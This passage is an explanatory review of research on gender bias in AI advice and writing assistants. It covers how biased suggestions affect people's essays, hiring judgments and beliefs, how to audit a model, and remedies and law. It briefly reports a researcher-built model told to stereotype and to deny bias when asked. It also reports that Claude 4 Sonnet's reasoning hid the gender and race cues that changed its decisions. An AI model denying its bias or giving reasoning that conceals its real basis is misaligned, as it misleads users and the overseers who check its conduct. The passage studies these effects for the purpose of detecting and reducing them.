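*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest effect. The researchers asked 123 students, most of them close to graduating, to write a career plan for a fictional recent graduate. Each student read one short biography. There were four biographies, each with two agentic and two communal experiences, and each came in a woman's and a man's version that differed only in name and pronouns. One described someone who had won a regional hackathon, run a pitch competition, helped rural women gain confidence in English and held weekly check-ins for students during exams.

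One group wrote without AI. The other two had to send at least three prompts to Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers had given hidden instructions. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model to avoid stereotypical jobs and rely only on the person's experience, skills and interests. For the other, they described men as driven and suited to leadership and women as warm and suited to collaborative roles, and told the model to suggest stereotypical jobs and deny any bias if asked.

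The researchers used two measures. A program labelled every sentence of an essay as agentic or communal, and the essay's score was the share of agentic sentences. The *agentic gap* compares the average scores:

$$\text{agentic gap} = \text{average for essays about men} - \text{average for essays about women}$$

The *congruence rate* concerns the recommended job:

$$\text{congruence rate} = \frac{\text{essays that recommend a job typical of the person's gender}}{\text{all essays}}$$

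A job counts as typical of a gender if that gender makes up more than 60% of its workers in the United States. Recommending teaching to a woman therefore raises the rate, while recommending it to a man lowers it, as does recommending a job typical of neither gender to anyone.

| | No AI | Neutral instructions | Stereotyping instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| Agentic score, essays about men | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.723 |
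| Agentic score, essays about women | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.481 |
| Agentic gap | 0.117 | 0.032 | 0.242 |
| Congruence rate | 45% | 39% | 71% |

The stereotyping assistant changed the essays about women but had little effect on those about men. Students who used it recommended a typically female job to 70% of the women, compared with 15% in the neutral group. The difference in congruence rates between the two AI groups is well supported, but the difference between the stereotyping group and the group without AI is less certain and would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for three comparisons.

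Hossain and colleagues also had both versions of the model write career plans alone, so we can estimate how much of the difference between the versions carried over to the students. The models' congruence rates were 74% and 35%, a difference of 39 percentage points. The students' rates differed by 32 points, about five-sixths as much. For the agentic gap, about two-thirds of the difference between the models carried over.

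Some of this high uptake may be copying. Students could ask the model for a complete plan and edit the result, and they had little reason to object on behalf of an imaginary person. None of the 42 students in the stereotyping group reported anything unusual about the suggestions. Hossain and colleagues suggest that students can unknowingly internalise stereotypes this way, but they measured the essays and not the students' beliefs.

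The researchers had also instructed the model to be biased, which made its bias much stronger than any found in the audits of career advice. They had told the neutral assistant to avoid stereotypes, so it wasn't an ordinary chatbot either. The experiment shows that students will pass on a strong bias, but not what happens when they use Llama without special instructions.

Students in the neutral group recommended typically male jobs to 62% of the men and 60% of the women, so their assistant may still have had a default despite the group's low congruence rate. The congruence rate would not detect a default that was the same for both genders. If every student had recommended engineering, the rate would have been about 50%, even though the advice ignored gender.

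### Stories written with a phone keyboard

For *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) built a keyboard that suggests one word at a time, as phone keyboards do, and asked people to finish seven short stories with it. One began with a new president's first 100 days and another with a visit to the doctor. Of the 414 people whose work they analysed, 340 saw suggestions and 74 saw none. The researchers instructed the model to suggest stereotypical words for some stories, such as "he" for the president, and counter-stereotypical words for others.

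The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Stereotypical suggestions did not significantly change the characters' gender in any story where the writer could choose it. Hossain and colleagues wrongly cite this experiment as showing that biased suggestions increased stereotypes. The ratio of male to female presidents rose from 14.7 to 34.3, but there were so few female presidents that a handful more or less would change it a great deal. Only 74 people wrote without suggestions, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate increase in stereotypes.

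Writers already made nearly all their presidents men, so they had little room to become more stereotypical. They had far more room to become less stereotypical, and some did, although male characters still outnumbered female ones. Writers also rejected counter-stereotypical suggestions more often than stereotypical ones. About 26% of detectives in the United States are women, and Baumler and Daumé estimate that a keyboard would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time for the finished stories to match that share.

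Hossain and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) gave AI suggestions to people writing peer reviews in German and found no gender bias in the resulting text. The suggestions had no measurable gender bias for people to pass on, so the result can't show whether they would have resisted a stereotype.

### Describing a job candidate with suggested phrases

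For *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) recruited 672 Americans to judge two financial analyst candidates with equally good résumés, Jennifer and John. Participants wrote about 150 words on each candidate with an autocomplete tool based on GPT-4o, and had to look at its suggestions at least eight times.

All three groups saw neutral suggestions for John. The suggestions for Jennifer were neutral in one group, emphasised warmth in another and emphasised competence in the third. Participants accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions, and the accepted text made up roughly 40% of the words in their evaluations. They then rated the candidates while looking at what they had written.

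| | Neutral phrases for Jennifer | Warmth phrases | Competence phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average salary for Jennifer | $64,132 | $64,174 | $64,446 |
| Average salary for John | $65,116 | $64,845 | $64,802 |
| Gap | $984 | $671 | $356 |
| Would hire Jennifer | 41.5% | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Would rather work with Jennifer (of about 220 in each group) | 149 | 158 | 126 |

Liu, Lee and Bai conclude that competence phrases eliminated the salary gap, but a gap of $356 remained, which was too small to be statistically significant. Their tests compared Jennifer with John within each group, so they don't establish that the gap was smaller in one group than in another. Compared with the neutral group, Jennifer's average offer rose by $314 and John's fell by the same amount, so half of the narrowing came from lower offers to John.

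The other effects on how people judged Jennifer were modest. The competence group rated her technical skill slightly higher than the neutral group did, but the difference wasn't significant. More people in the competence group than in the warmth group trusted her to lead a difficult project (98 against 75), though not clearly more than in the neutral group. The hiring choice didn't change significantly.

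Phrases closest to a model's usual stereotype, such as those describing Jennifer as warm, lowered the rating of her technical skill relative to John's but didn't widen the salary gap. The gap was largest with neutral phrases, so much of the preference for John must have come from the participants.

The competence phrases made fewer people want to work with Jennifer and lowered her ratings for warmth and friendliness. Liu, Lee and Bai say this may be a sign of backlash against a woman who seems forceful.

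The experiment is weak evidence of backlash because the tool also offered negative phrases, such as "less approachable in group settings" and "takes charge too much" in the competence group. Participants who accepted such a phrase had described Jennifer as a difficult colleague, and they might have avoided a man described the same way. John never received these phrases, so the experiment didn't test whether people would also have liked him less. The negotiation experiments by Bowles and colleagues are better evidence because they compared women and men who had done the same thing.

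### Whether beliefs change as well as words

People can accept a suggested phrase without believing it, but writing with AI does seem to affect opinions, at least on political questions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. A biased writing assistant doubled the chance that a participant's paragraph took its side. In a survey afterwards, the people who had used it also reported holding that opinion significantly more often.

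Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of change in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the position in the suggestions, and most didn't notice the bias. The topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

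Beliefs about gender may be harder to change than opinions on voting rights for felons, because many people have no firm view on felon voting but have heard about women and men since childhood. The suggestions in these experiments also contained arguments for a position, while a chatbot can rank remote work first for Emma without stating anything about women.

Research on gender beliefs began with image search. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) report in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* that, in a study by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), people who had seen stereotypical image search results for occupations favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who had seen less stereotypical ones. Sim and colleagues tested image generators in three studies with 1,881 Americans. Participants chose prompts such as "physicist" or "nurse" from a list, saw four pictures for each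 and rated how realistic they looked.

Afterwards, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Someone who connects brilliance with men will sort faster when words for men and words such as "genius" share a key. A score above zero indicates that association, and a higher score indicates a stronger one.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
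|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| Objects only, such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Only the stereotypical gender in each job | 0.18 | – | – |
| Mostly the stereotypical gender | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men for each job | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Only the counter-stereotypical gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures didn't strengthen the association. Counter-stereotypical pictures weakened it in Study 1, but in Study 2 the score was significantly lower only compared with people who had seen no pictures, and in Study 3 the effect disappeared. Together, the studies don't show a dependable effect in either direction. Participants' openly stated views, such as whether geniuses are more often men, also didn't change significantly with the pictures in Study 1.

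This null result deserves some weight because the stereotypical pictures were what Stable Diffusion XL produced without any instruction about gender. Only 2% of the software developers it depicted looked like women, compared with about 20% of real software developers in the United States. However, Sim and colleagues made their groups large enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller one. Looking at pictures for a few minutes may also have little effect on an association that people have held for decades. Participants who used image generators more often did express more sexist views, but the studies can't show whether the use or the views came first.

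The search experiments may have found effects because their questions were more closely related to the pictures. Guilbeault and colleagues, for example, asked people to estimate the ages of workers in the occupations whose pictures they had just chosen. A picture of a young nurse is direct, if poor, evidence of how old nurses are, but it is much less informative about whether men are brilliant.

Reading openly sexist statements also has little immediate effect. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues showed 1,247 Americans short social media exchanges, some of which included sexist claims, such as that women are bad at science. Neither the claims nor rebuttals written by ChatGPT significantly changed how strongly participants associated women with family and men with careers. Participants who had read unanswered stereotypes agreed slightly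 less with stereotypes afterwards, though the difference was too small to mean much.

A reader can recognise "women are bad at science" as a stereotype and reject it, but Emma can't easily recognise one in a sensible list of things to negotiate. This makes subtle defaults more likely than crude ones to influence people, though no experiment described here compares the two directly. People may also be less suspicious of a machine. The Bavarian research institute bidt reports preliminary findings that people see AI systems as fairer than human creators of texts and images.

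### Following a recommendation

A recommendation can affect a decision without changing beliefs, because accepting it is the easiest thing to do. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 people who screened candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. Without AI, people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time, according to a summary in *BiasLab* (2026).

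The simulated AI was biased by race, not gender, and 90% was the highest rate in any condition. The experiment is still relevant because the participants showed no preference of their own before the AI introduced one. People would probably also copy recommendations biased by gender, but the effect could be larger or smaller.

Studies of gender-biased recommendations have had less uniform results. Baumler and Daumé review one in which people read biographies and guessed the person's occupation with help from a biased program. With one type of program, the person and the program together made less gender-biased decisions than either did alone, but with a simpler type they made more biased ones. People can improve on a program by accepting its good suggestions and rejecting its stereotyped ones, but if they do the reverse, they add their own bias to the program's.

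People's existing beliefs affect which suggestions they accept. In another experiment in the same review, people who made more gender-biased decisions on their own relied more on a gendered AI than on an ungendered one. In studies of career and college subject recommendations, participants generally preferred the gender-biased suggestions to the corrected ones, and in one study this preference was stronger among women. A model's default suggestion therefore probably has the most influence on people who already partly agree with it. Counting how many people accept the default may overstate its effect, since some of them would have made the same choice without it.

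Professionals can also use a model in ways that reduce a disparity. Baumler and Daumé cite research on staff who decide which calls to child welfare services need investigation. The model's recommendations narrowed the gap between Black and White children in those decisions. This research also concerned race rather than gender, but it shows why adding a model's bias to a person's does not predict the final decision.

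### Compared with what people would have done

Whether a model makes people's decisions more stereotypical depends on how stereotypical they would have been without it. The people in these experiments showed gender stereotypes even without AI. Baumler and Daumé's unaided participants made doctors men six times as often as women. The students who wrote without AI described men in more agentic terms than women with the same biography, although that difference was barely significant.

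People also hold stereotypes that they don't readily admit to. Kiritchenko and colleagues measured this by showing participants a list of statements and asking only how many they agreed with. Half the participants saw four harmless statements, such as "Apples taste better than bananas". The other half saw the same four plus "Women are better caretakers than men". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agreed with the extra statement, which was about 42%. About 11% agreed that men are better leaders.

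In some tasks, models give more stereotyped responses than people do. Lee, in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, reports that Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck (2026) compared ratings, stories and images from ChatGPT with human-made content and found larger gender-stereotypical differences in ChatGPT's output. The models that completed stories about animals also wrote far fewer female characters than people did.

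In other tasks, the models compare favourably with people. When recent models write about people at work, they make most of the characters women, even if their ranking of jobs is stereotypical. They are usually slightly more likely to select a woman for interview than a man with the same résumé, while Liu, Lee and Bai's participants preferred John after neutral suggestions. When Llama wrote career plans alone under neutral instructions, its agentic gap was 0.019, compared with 0.117 for the students without AI. These comparisons involve different tasks and populations, so they can't show whether models or people are more biased overall.

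These experiments suggest that the same chatbot could make a manager's shortlist less biased and a child's bedtime story more biased. The evidence on family decisions is thinner. If a parent already assumes that the mother will stay home with a sick child, a model could repeat that assumption or suggest a more equal arrangement. The experiments didn't test which happens more often.

### Why a shared mistake differs from a scattered one

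Even a model no more stereotyped than the average person could have a different effect than one person does, because so many people ask the same model. Hossain and colleagues cite survey figures showing that students' use of AI rose from 66% to 92% between 2024 and 2025. Baumler and Daumé cite a figure showing that 44% of Americans use predictive text at least somewhat often. Neither source's figures show how many people ask a chatbot about their pay, their marriage or their childcare, and the harm described in this reference depends on that number.

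Suppose Emma asks three advisers, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly assuming that she wants flexible hours above all. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three make this one is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so she will usually hear at least one other opinion. If all three instead repeat the same answer from one model, and that answer has a 30% chance of containing the mistake, the chance that all three make it is 30%, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

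The same difference appears in averages. If each adviser's error varies around zero with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ advisers' errors has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as Emma asks more people. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance never falls below half its original value, however many people she asks.

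Human advisers aren't fully independent either, as the professionals in Gallen and Wasserman's experiment showed, and a chatbot's answers vary from run to run. Human advisers and chatbots therefore differ in degree. That difference may persist when Emma tries a second chatbot, since all four models in the audit by Born and colleagues leaned in the same direction.

People may also learn a machine's bias more easily because it is consistent. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people to judge whether the average expression in groups of 12 faces was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder. Before seeing any AI answers, participants chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups, and after each first answer they saw the answer of an AI that chose "more sad" about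 65% of the time. Across these groups, participants' first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, reaching 61.4% by the end.

People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's did not become more biased. Those who saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person shifted less than those who knew the source, so trust in the machine seems to explain part of the effect. Glickman and Sharot attribute another part to noise, because human answers vary so much that a small bias is hard to pick up, while an AI repeats its bias more regularly.

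This experiment is good evidence that people can absorb a bias from a machine without being told to. But judging faces is an unfamiliar task with little at stake, and participants got 300 answers in quick succession, whereas most people negotiate a salary once every few years. The experiment is therefore a better model for a recruiter who reads AI scores all day than for Emma.

### Whether the defaults feed back into later models

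If people accept a stereotype from a model and publish it, a later model may train on their text and learn the stereotype again. Glickman and Sharot tested two parts of such a loop. They collected answers from 50 people, who chose "more sad" for 53% of the faces, and trained an image-recognition program on those answers. The program chose "more sad" 65% of the time, and working with it made a new group of people more biased.

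The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3% bias, its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because always giving the more common answer was the most accurate option. The researchers did not train another program on answers from people the first one had influenced, so they did not show the bias growing over repeated rounds. Their program was also much simpler than a language model.

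A short calculation shows what would decide the outcome. Let $h$ be the stereotypical lean in text that people write alone, $q$ the share of training text that comes from earlier models, and $a$ the factor by which a model multiplies the lean of its training text. If each new model learns from such a mixture, the lean $m$ eventually settles where

$$m = a\big[(1-q)h + qm\big], \quad \text{so} \quad m = \frac{a(1-q)h}{1-aq}$$

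as long as $aq$ is below 1. The next table uses a human lean of 5 percentage points. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Share of training text from earlier models | Model exaggerates the lean by a fifth ($a$ = 1.2) | Model halves the lean ($a$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 20% | 6.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 60% | 8.6 points | 1.4 points |

Feedback strengthens a stereotype if models exaggerate it and weakens it if they reduce it. Either effect is small while most training text comes from people. The calculation relies on the doubtful assumptions that people's own bias never changes and that developers don't filter the text.

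Whether model-written stories would add more male or more female characters to training text depends on the task. The animal stories would add more male characters than people's own stories do, while stories about workers would add more women. People also edit what a model gives them. The agentic gap was smaller in the students' essays than in the model's own, and participants in Baumler and Daumé's study put back many of the male characters that the keyboard's suggestions would have replaced. Gender stereotypes could snowball as models train on model-written text, but these experiments don't show that happening.

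### The experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments combined an ordinary model, people using it for their own purposes, and a measured outcome in their lives. Hossain and colleagues, Baumler and Daumé, and Liu, Lee and Bai all told their models how to treat gender. Sim and colleagues used stereotypical output that a model had produced without such instructions, but they measured associations and opinions. In every experiment on gendered writing, participants wrote about someone else, usually a fictional person.

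People may resist advice more when it concerns themselves. Emma knows whether she wants to work from home, while a student had no way of knowing what a fictitious graduate wanted. But people planning their own careers may also be more willing to follow advice that sounds safe if they worry about how an employer will react, which someone writing a plan for a stranger doesn't.

In the missing experiment, a chatbot would advise people who are about to negotiate with an employer. Researchers would give the chatbot the person's gender for a random half of them and withhold it for the other half, then record what each person asked for and what the employer agreed to. Any consistent difference between the two groups would come from the model's use of gender, because random assignment would balance women's preferences across them.

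Such an experiment would have to be large. If the gender cue raised the share of women who put flexible hours first from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,560 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hossain and colleagues had about 40 students in each group, which was enough to detect the strong bias they had instructed their chatbot to show, but not a bias as weak as an ordinary chatbot's is likely to be.

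## How to test for the effect, reduce it and assign responsibility

An employer or council that uses a chatbot can test it for gender defaults without the developer's help. A paired audit needs only a set of prompts and a way to send each one many times, but a careless design can hide a real gap or produce a false one.

### How to run a paired audit

The audit should copy the real task as closely as possible, including any documents and hidden instructions the model receives in use. Rickman's care study came close by having models summarise real social workers' descriptions. A council that uses a model to write such summaries would learn little from asking it whether women make better nurses.

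One prompt isn't enough, however often the auditor repeats it, because the gap may be peculiar to that prompt. Suppose the auditor writes $k$ versions of the task and collects $m$ answers per gender for each. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the true gap varies between versions with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{km}}$$

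Suppose that $\sigma$ is \$10,000 and $\tau$ is \$2,000. Asking one question 800 times per gender gives a standard error of about \$2,060. Asking 40 questions 20 times each takes the same number of answers but gives a standard error of about \$590. (These figures are invented.)

The auditor should test each version with several gender cues, because a name can affect an answer differently from "I am a woman". They should use many names for each gender, since any one name may also suggest an age, a class or an ethnicity. A version with no cue provides a baseline. Swapping one woman's name for another's shows how much the answers change when the gender stays the same.

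The number of answers depends on how small a gap the auditor wants to find. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when no gap exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist (80% *power*). The number of answers needed for each gender is then

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

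| Standardised gap | Answers per gender, one comparison | Answers per gender, 25 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 800 | 1,580 |
| 0.30 | 175 | 345 |
| 0.56 | 50 | 100 |

The top and bottom rows are the smallest and largest salary gaps that Born and colleagues found in the four models they tested. The last column is for an audit that, like theirs, also compares 25 negotiable terms. If a model had no bias, 25 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 72% of the time. Dividing the 5% by 25 corrects for this but roughly doubles the number of answers needed.

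The auditor should write rules for scoring open answers before seeing any results. For the parent with the feverish four-year-old, scorers might record which parent stays home, how many hours off are requested in the draft, and whether it is worded as a request for the manager's permission or as an announcement of a plan. They should also count omissions, since Gemma's summaries of women differed from those of men mainly in what they left out. The auditor should mask names and pronouns before scoring so that scorers don't know the user's gender. If a model does the scoring, people should check a sample of its scores.

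The result applies to one version of the model with one set of hidden instructions. If either changes, the auditor has to run the test again.

### Why a good benchmark score is weak evidence

Developers usually test for bias with a *benchmark*, a standard set of questions for comparing models. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such a benchmark predicts how models behave in more realistic tasks.

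The benchmark measured how likely a model was to continue the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", with a male word ("he") or a female one ("she"). It covered 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For the realistic tasks, the researchers asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of an imaginary customer, and a reading exercise for people learning English. They generated at least 30 texts per job for each task and used the pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

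They scored every test in three ways, which correspond to different ideas of what an unbiased model would do:

$$\text{neutrality} = \text{average of } |\text{male share} - \text{female share}|$$

$$\text{skew} = \text{average of } (\text{male share} - \text{female share})$$

$$\text{stereotype} = \text{average of } (\text{stereotypical share} - \text{counter-stereotypical share})$$

Some invented models show how much the choice of score matters.

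| Model's behaviour | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every character a woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the stereotype 70% of the time | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chooses women and men equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model resembles recent chatbots that write most working characters as women, and it would pass a test that measured only stereotyping. A model that matched the real workforce would be more like the third, so its accuracy would make it fail two of the three measures.

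Lum and colleagues ranked the models from least to most biased on the benchmark and on each realistic task, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean they matched perfectly.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

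The average correlation was 0.12. Results on one realistic task also barely predicted results on another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write unbalanced language exercises.

These correlations are imprecise because the researchers tested nine models but could run the benchmark on only seven. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the benchmark could have some predictive value that the study was too small to detect. The models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also old. Lum and colleagues conclude that there is not yet evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for bias in real use, and their results don't support a stronger claim.

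Developers have nonetheless relied on such benchmarks. A new model usually comes with a *system card*, in which the company describes its safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, reported scores on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Its questions might ask whether a boy or a girl is better at maths when the text doesn't say. A model can be trained to answer that there isn't enough information and still suggest a lower salary to Emma than to Daniel. OpenAI's study of names in real ChatGPT requests was closer to how people use a chatbot.

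### Removing gender from the prompt

The simplest remedy is to delete names, titles and pronouns from the text before giving it to the model. If this makes Laura's and David's prompts identical, any remaining difference between their answers is due to chance.

Even without names, other details can reveal a candidate's race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took résumés without names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges may signal more than race, but the researchers chose ones of similar academic standing. A women's college could reveal gender in the same way, though they didn't test one. Wording is even harder to remove. In the study by Keita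 and colleagues, descriptions of candidates affected salary estimates even when the descriptions conflicted with the names.

Deleting gender also removes it from questions where it matters, such as whether the American draft applies to the user. Equal treatment may still be poor. A model that tells every parent who writes about a sick child to stay at home gives mothers and fathers the same bad advice.

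### Telling the model how to treat gender

Anyone who writes prompts can easily add an anti-bias instruction. Karvonen and Marks tested four, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed description of fair hiring. In a simple test where models were asked whether to interview a candidate, the instructions reduced race and gender gaps almost to zero.

The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gaps returned, even though the prompts still included the anti-bias instructions. With Meta's description, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. Gender gaps favoured women and followed a similar pattern, but were generally smaller. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little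 difference.

Asking these models to reason before answering removed the bias in that setting, but the bias returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The top-10% test used an older version in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. An instruction that works in one hiring prompt may therefore fail after an employer changes another sentence in the prompt.

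A narrower instruction is to use only facts the user has stated, and not to guess the user's gender, family situation or priorities. A stated gender can still affect the answer when it is relevant. A similar instruction nearly eliminated explicit guesses in *DAIQ*, but a model could stop stating its guesses and still rank remote work higher for Emma.

Broad instructions can also make a model worse at recognising real differences between groups, or make it overcorrect towards women, as happened in the tests by Wang, Kazemi and their colleagues.

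### Asking what the user wants

A chatbot can avoid guessing Emma's priorities by asking for them, as long as she knows what she wants and says so. This adds one message, which some users will ignore. If Emma replies "just give me a list", the safest fallback is to give her the same list as everyone else. The question itself can also reflect a stereotype. A model might ask Laura about childcare and David about promotion, then give each of them advice that follows correctly from a biased question. A developer can prevent this by having the model ask everyone the same question, for example "Please rank pay, equity, location, hours and leave."

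An audit of this remedy has to cover the advice the model gives after the user answers its question. The auditor would give the same answer under a woman's and a man's name and compare the advice. If the advice still differs, the model is using gender even with the requested information.

### Training the model further or editing it

Developers can also train a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, and reward it for giving equivalent answers. The training applies to every user, and nobody has to remember to add an instruction. But training costs more, only someone with access to the model can do it, and its effect may not carry over to tasks outside the training examples. Post-training can also widen a gender gap, as it seems to have done in Qwen3's judgments of intimate conflicts.

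Karvonen and Marks tried a different method, which changes the model's internal numbers while it reads. The researchers first gave the model invented cases about women and men. At each layer, they averaged the lists of numbers that represented each group's text. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gave them a direction $u$ that separates female from male text. They did the same for race. They then found the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction, and moved every new list of numbers $v$ to it:

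$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that female text averages 3 along this direction and male text averages −1, which puts the midpoint at 1. Emma's résumé scores 4 and Daniel's scores −2. The edit sets both scores to 1 and changes nothing at right angles to the direction. Later layers then receive the same value along this direction for both résumés, although traces of gender may survive elsewhere.

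In the realistic hiring prompts, the edit reduced gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked on the résumés that mentioned colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction using different, invented text. How much the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge exam varied between models.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
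|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, but it comes from yes-or-no interview decisions, and the main figures concern race. The prompts typically lacked a detailed job description, which a real employer would include. Karvonen and Marks say that an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving, so the edit may not change which job terms it recommends to Emma. An employer who rents a closed model can't use the method because it requires access to the model's internal numbers.

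### When a remedy hides or reverses the gap

An audit after the remedy should compare more than the gap. The next table shows invented salary recommendations for the same job.

| | Woman | Man | No gender given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | $140,000 | $146,000 | $145,000 |
| Remedy A | $145,000 | $145,000 | $145,000 |
| Remedy B | $140,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Remedy C | $149,000 | $145,000 | $145,000 |

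Remedies A and B both close the gap, but B does so by giving everyone the lower figure. Remedy C reverses the gap, so men receive less than women. An auditor who tested only whether women still received less than men would approve all three.

An average can also hide gaps that cancel out. If a remedy leaves women \$5,000 behind men in engineering and \$5,000 ahead in nursing, the overall gap may be zero even though the model still stereotypes both jobs. A stereotype can remain in one part of an answer after another part is fixed, as when the salary becomes equal but remote work stays at the top of Emma's list.

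Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either.

### Employers and councils that use a model

Discrimination law mostly applies to organisations with power over someone's job, pay or access to services. If an employer rejects a woman because a model gave her a low score, the law can treat the score as part of the employer's decision.

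In Britain, the main law is the Equality Act 2010. Employers, service providers, associations and bodies that carry out public functions are responsible for applying it, according to the Scottish Government's *Equality and Human Rights Commission Code of Practice* (2026). An updated code for services, public functions and associations took effect on 5 August 2026. The Act protects men as well as women, which matters because many recent models slightly favour women for interviews.

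Councils must also meet the public sector equality duty. This duty covers decisions to buy or use AI, as the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, explains in *New guidance on AI and equality available to public sector bodies*. The EHRC's *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2025) warns that staff may not understand how a system they are buying works.

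A public authority probably can't defend itself by saying it didn't know its software might discriminate. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached the public sector equality duty by failing to recognise that its facial recognition software might discriminate by sex or race. The Discrimination Law Association concludes from the case that public authorities can't rely on a lack of evidence to satisfy the duty. A council would therefore be wise to run a test like Rickman's before using a model to summarise care records. Rickman has called for such systems to be transparent, rigorously tested for bias and subject to robust legal oversight (Winson, *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*).

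The duty requires public bodies to consider equality in their decisions, according to the Department for Education's *Equality Act 2010 and the Public Sector Equality Duty*, but it doesn't guarantee an equal result. To rely on the duty, the older woman whose summary plays down her illness would have to discover that a model wrote it.

### The EU's delayed rules

The EU's AI Act goes further by setting duties before anyone complains about a system. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. According to the annex reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, these include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and systems that make decisions about promotion or dismissal. Providers, the companies that supply such systems, will have to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

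As of December 2026, those duties don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them for employment systems until 2 December 2027. They will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. EU equality law already forbids employers to discriminate by sex, so the delay affects the duty to test more than the ban on discrimination.

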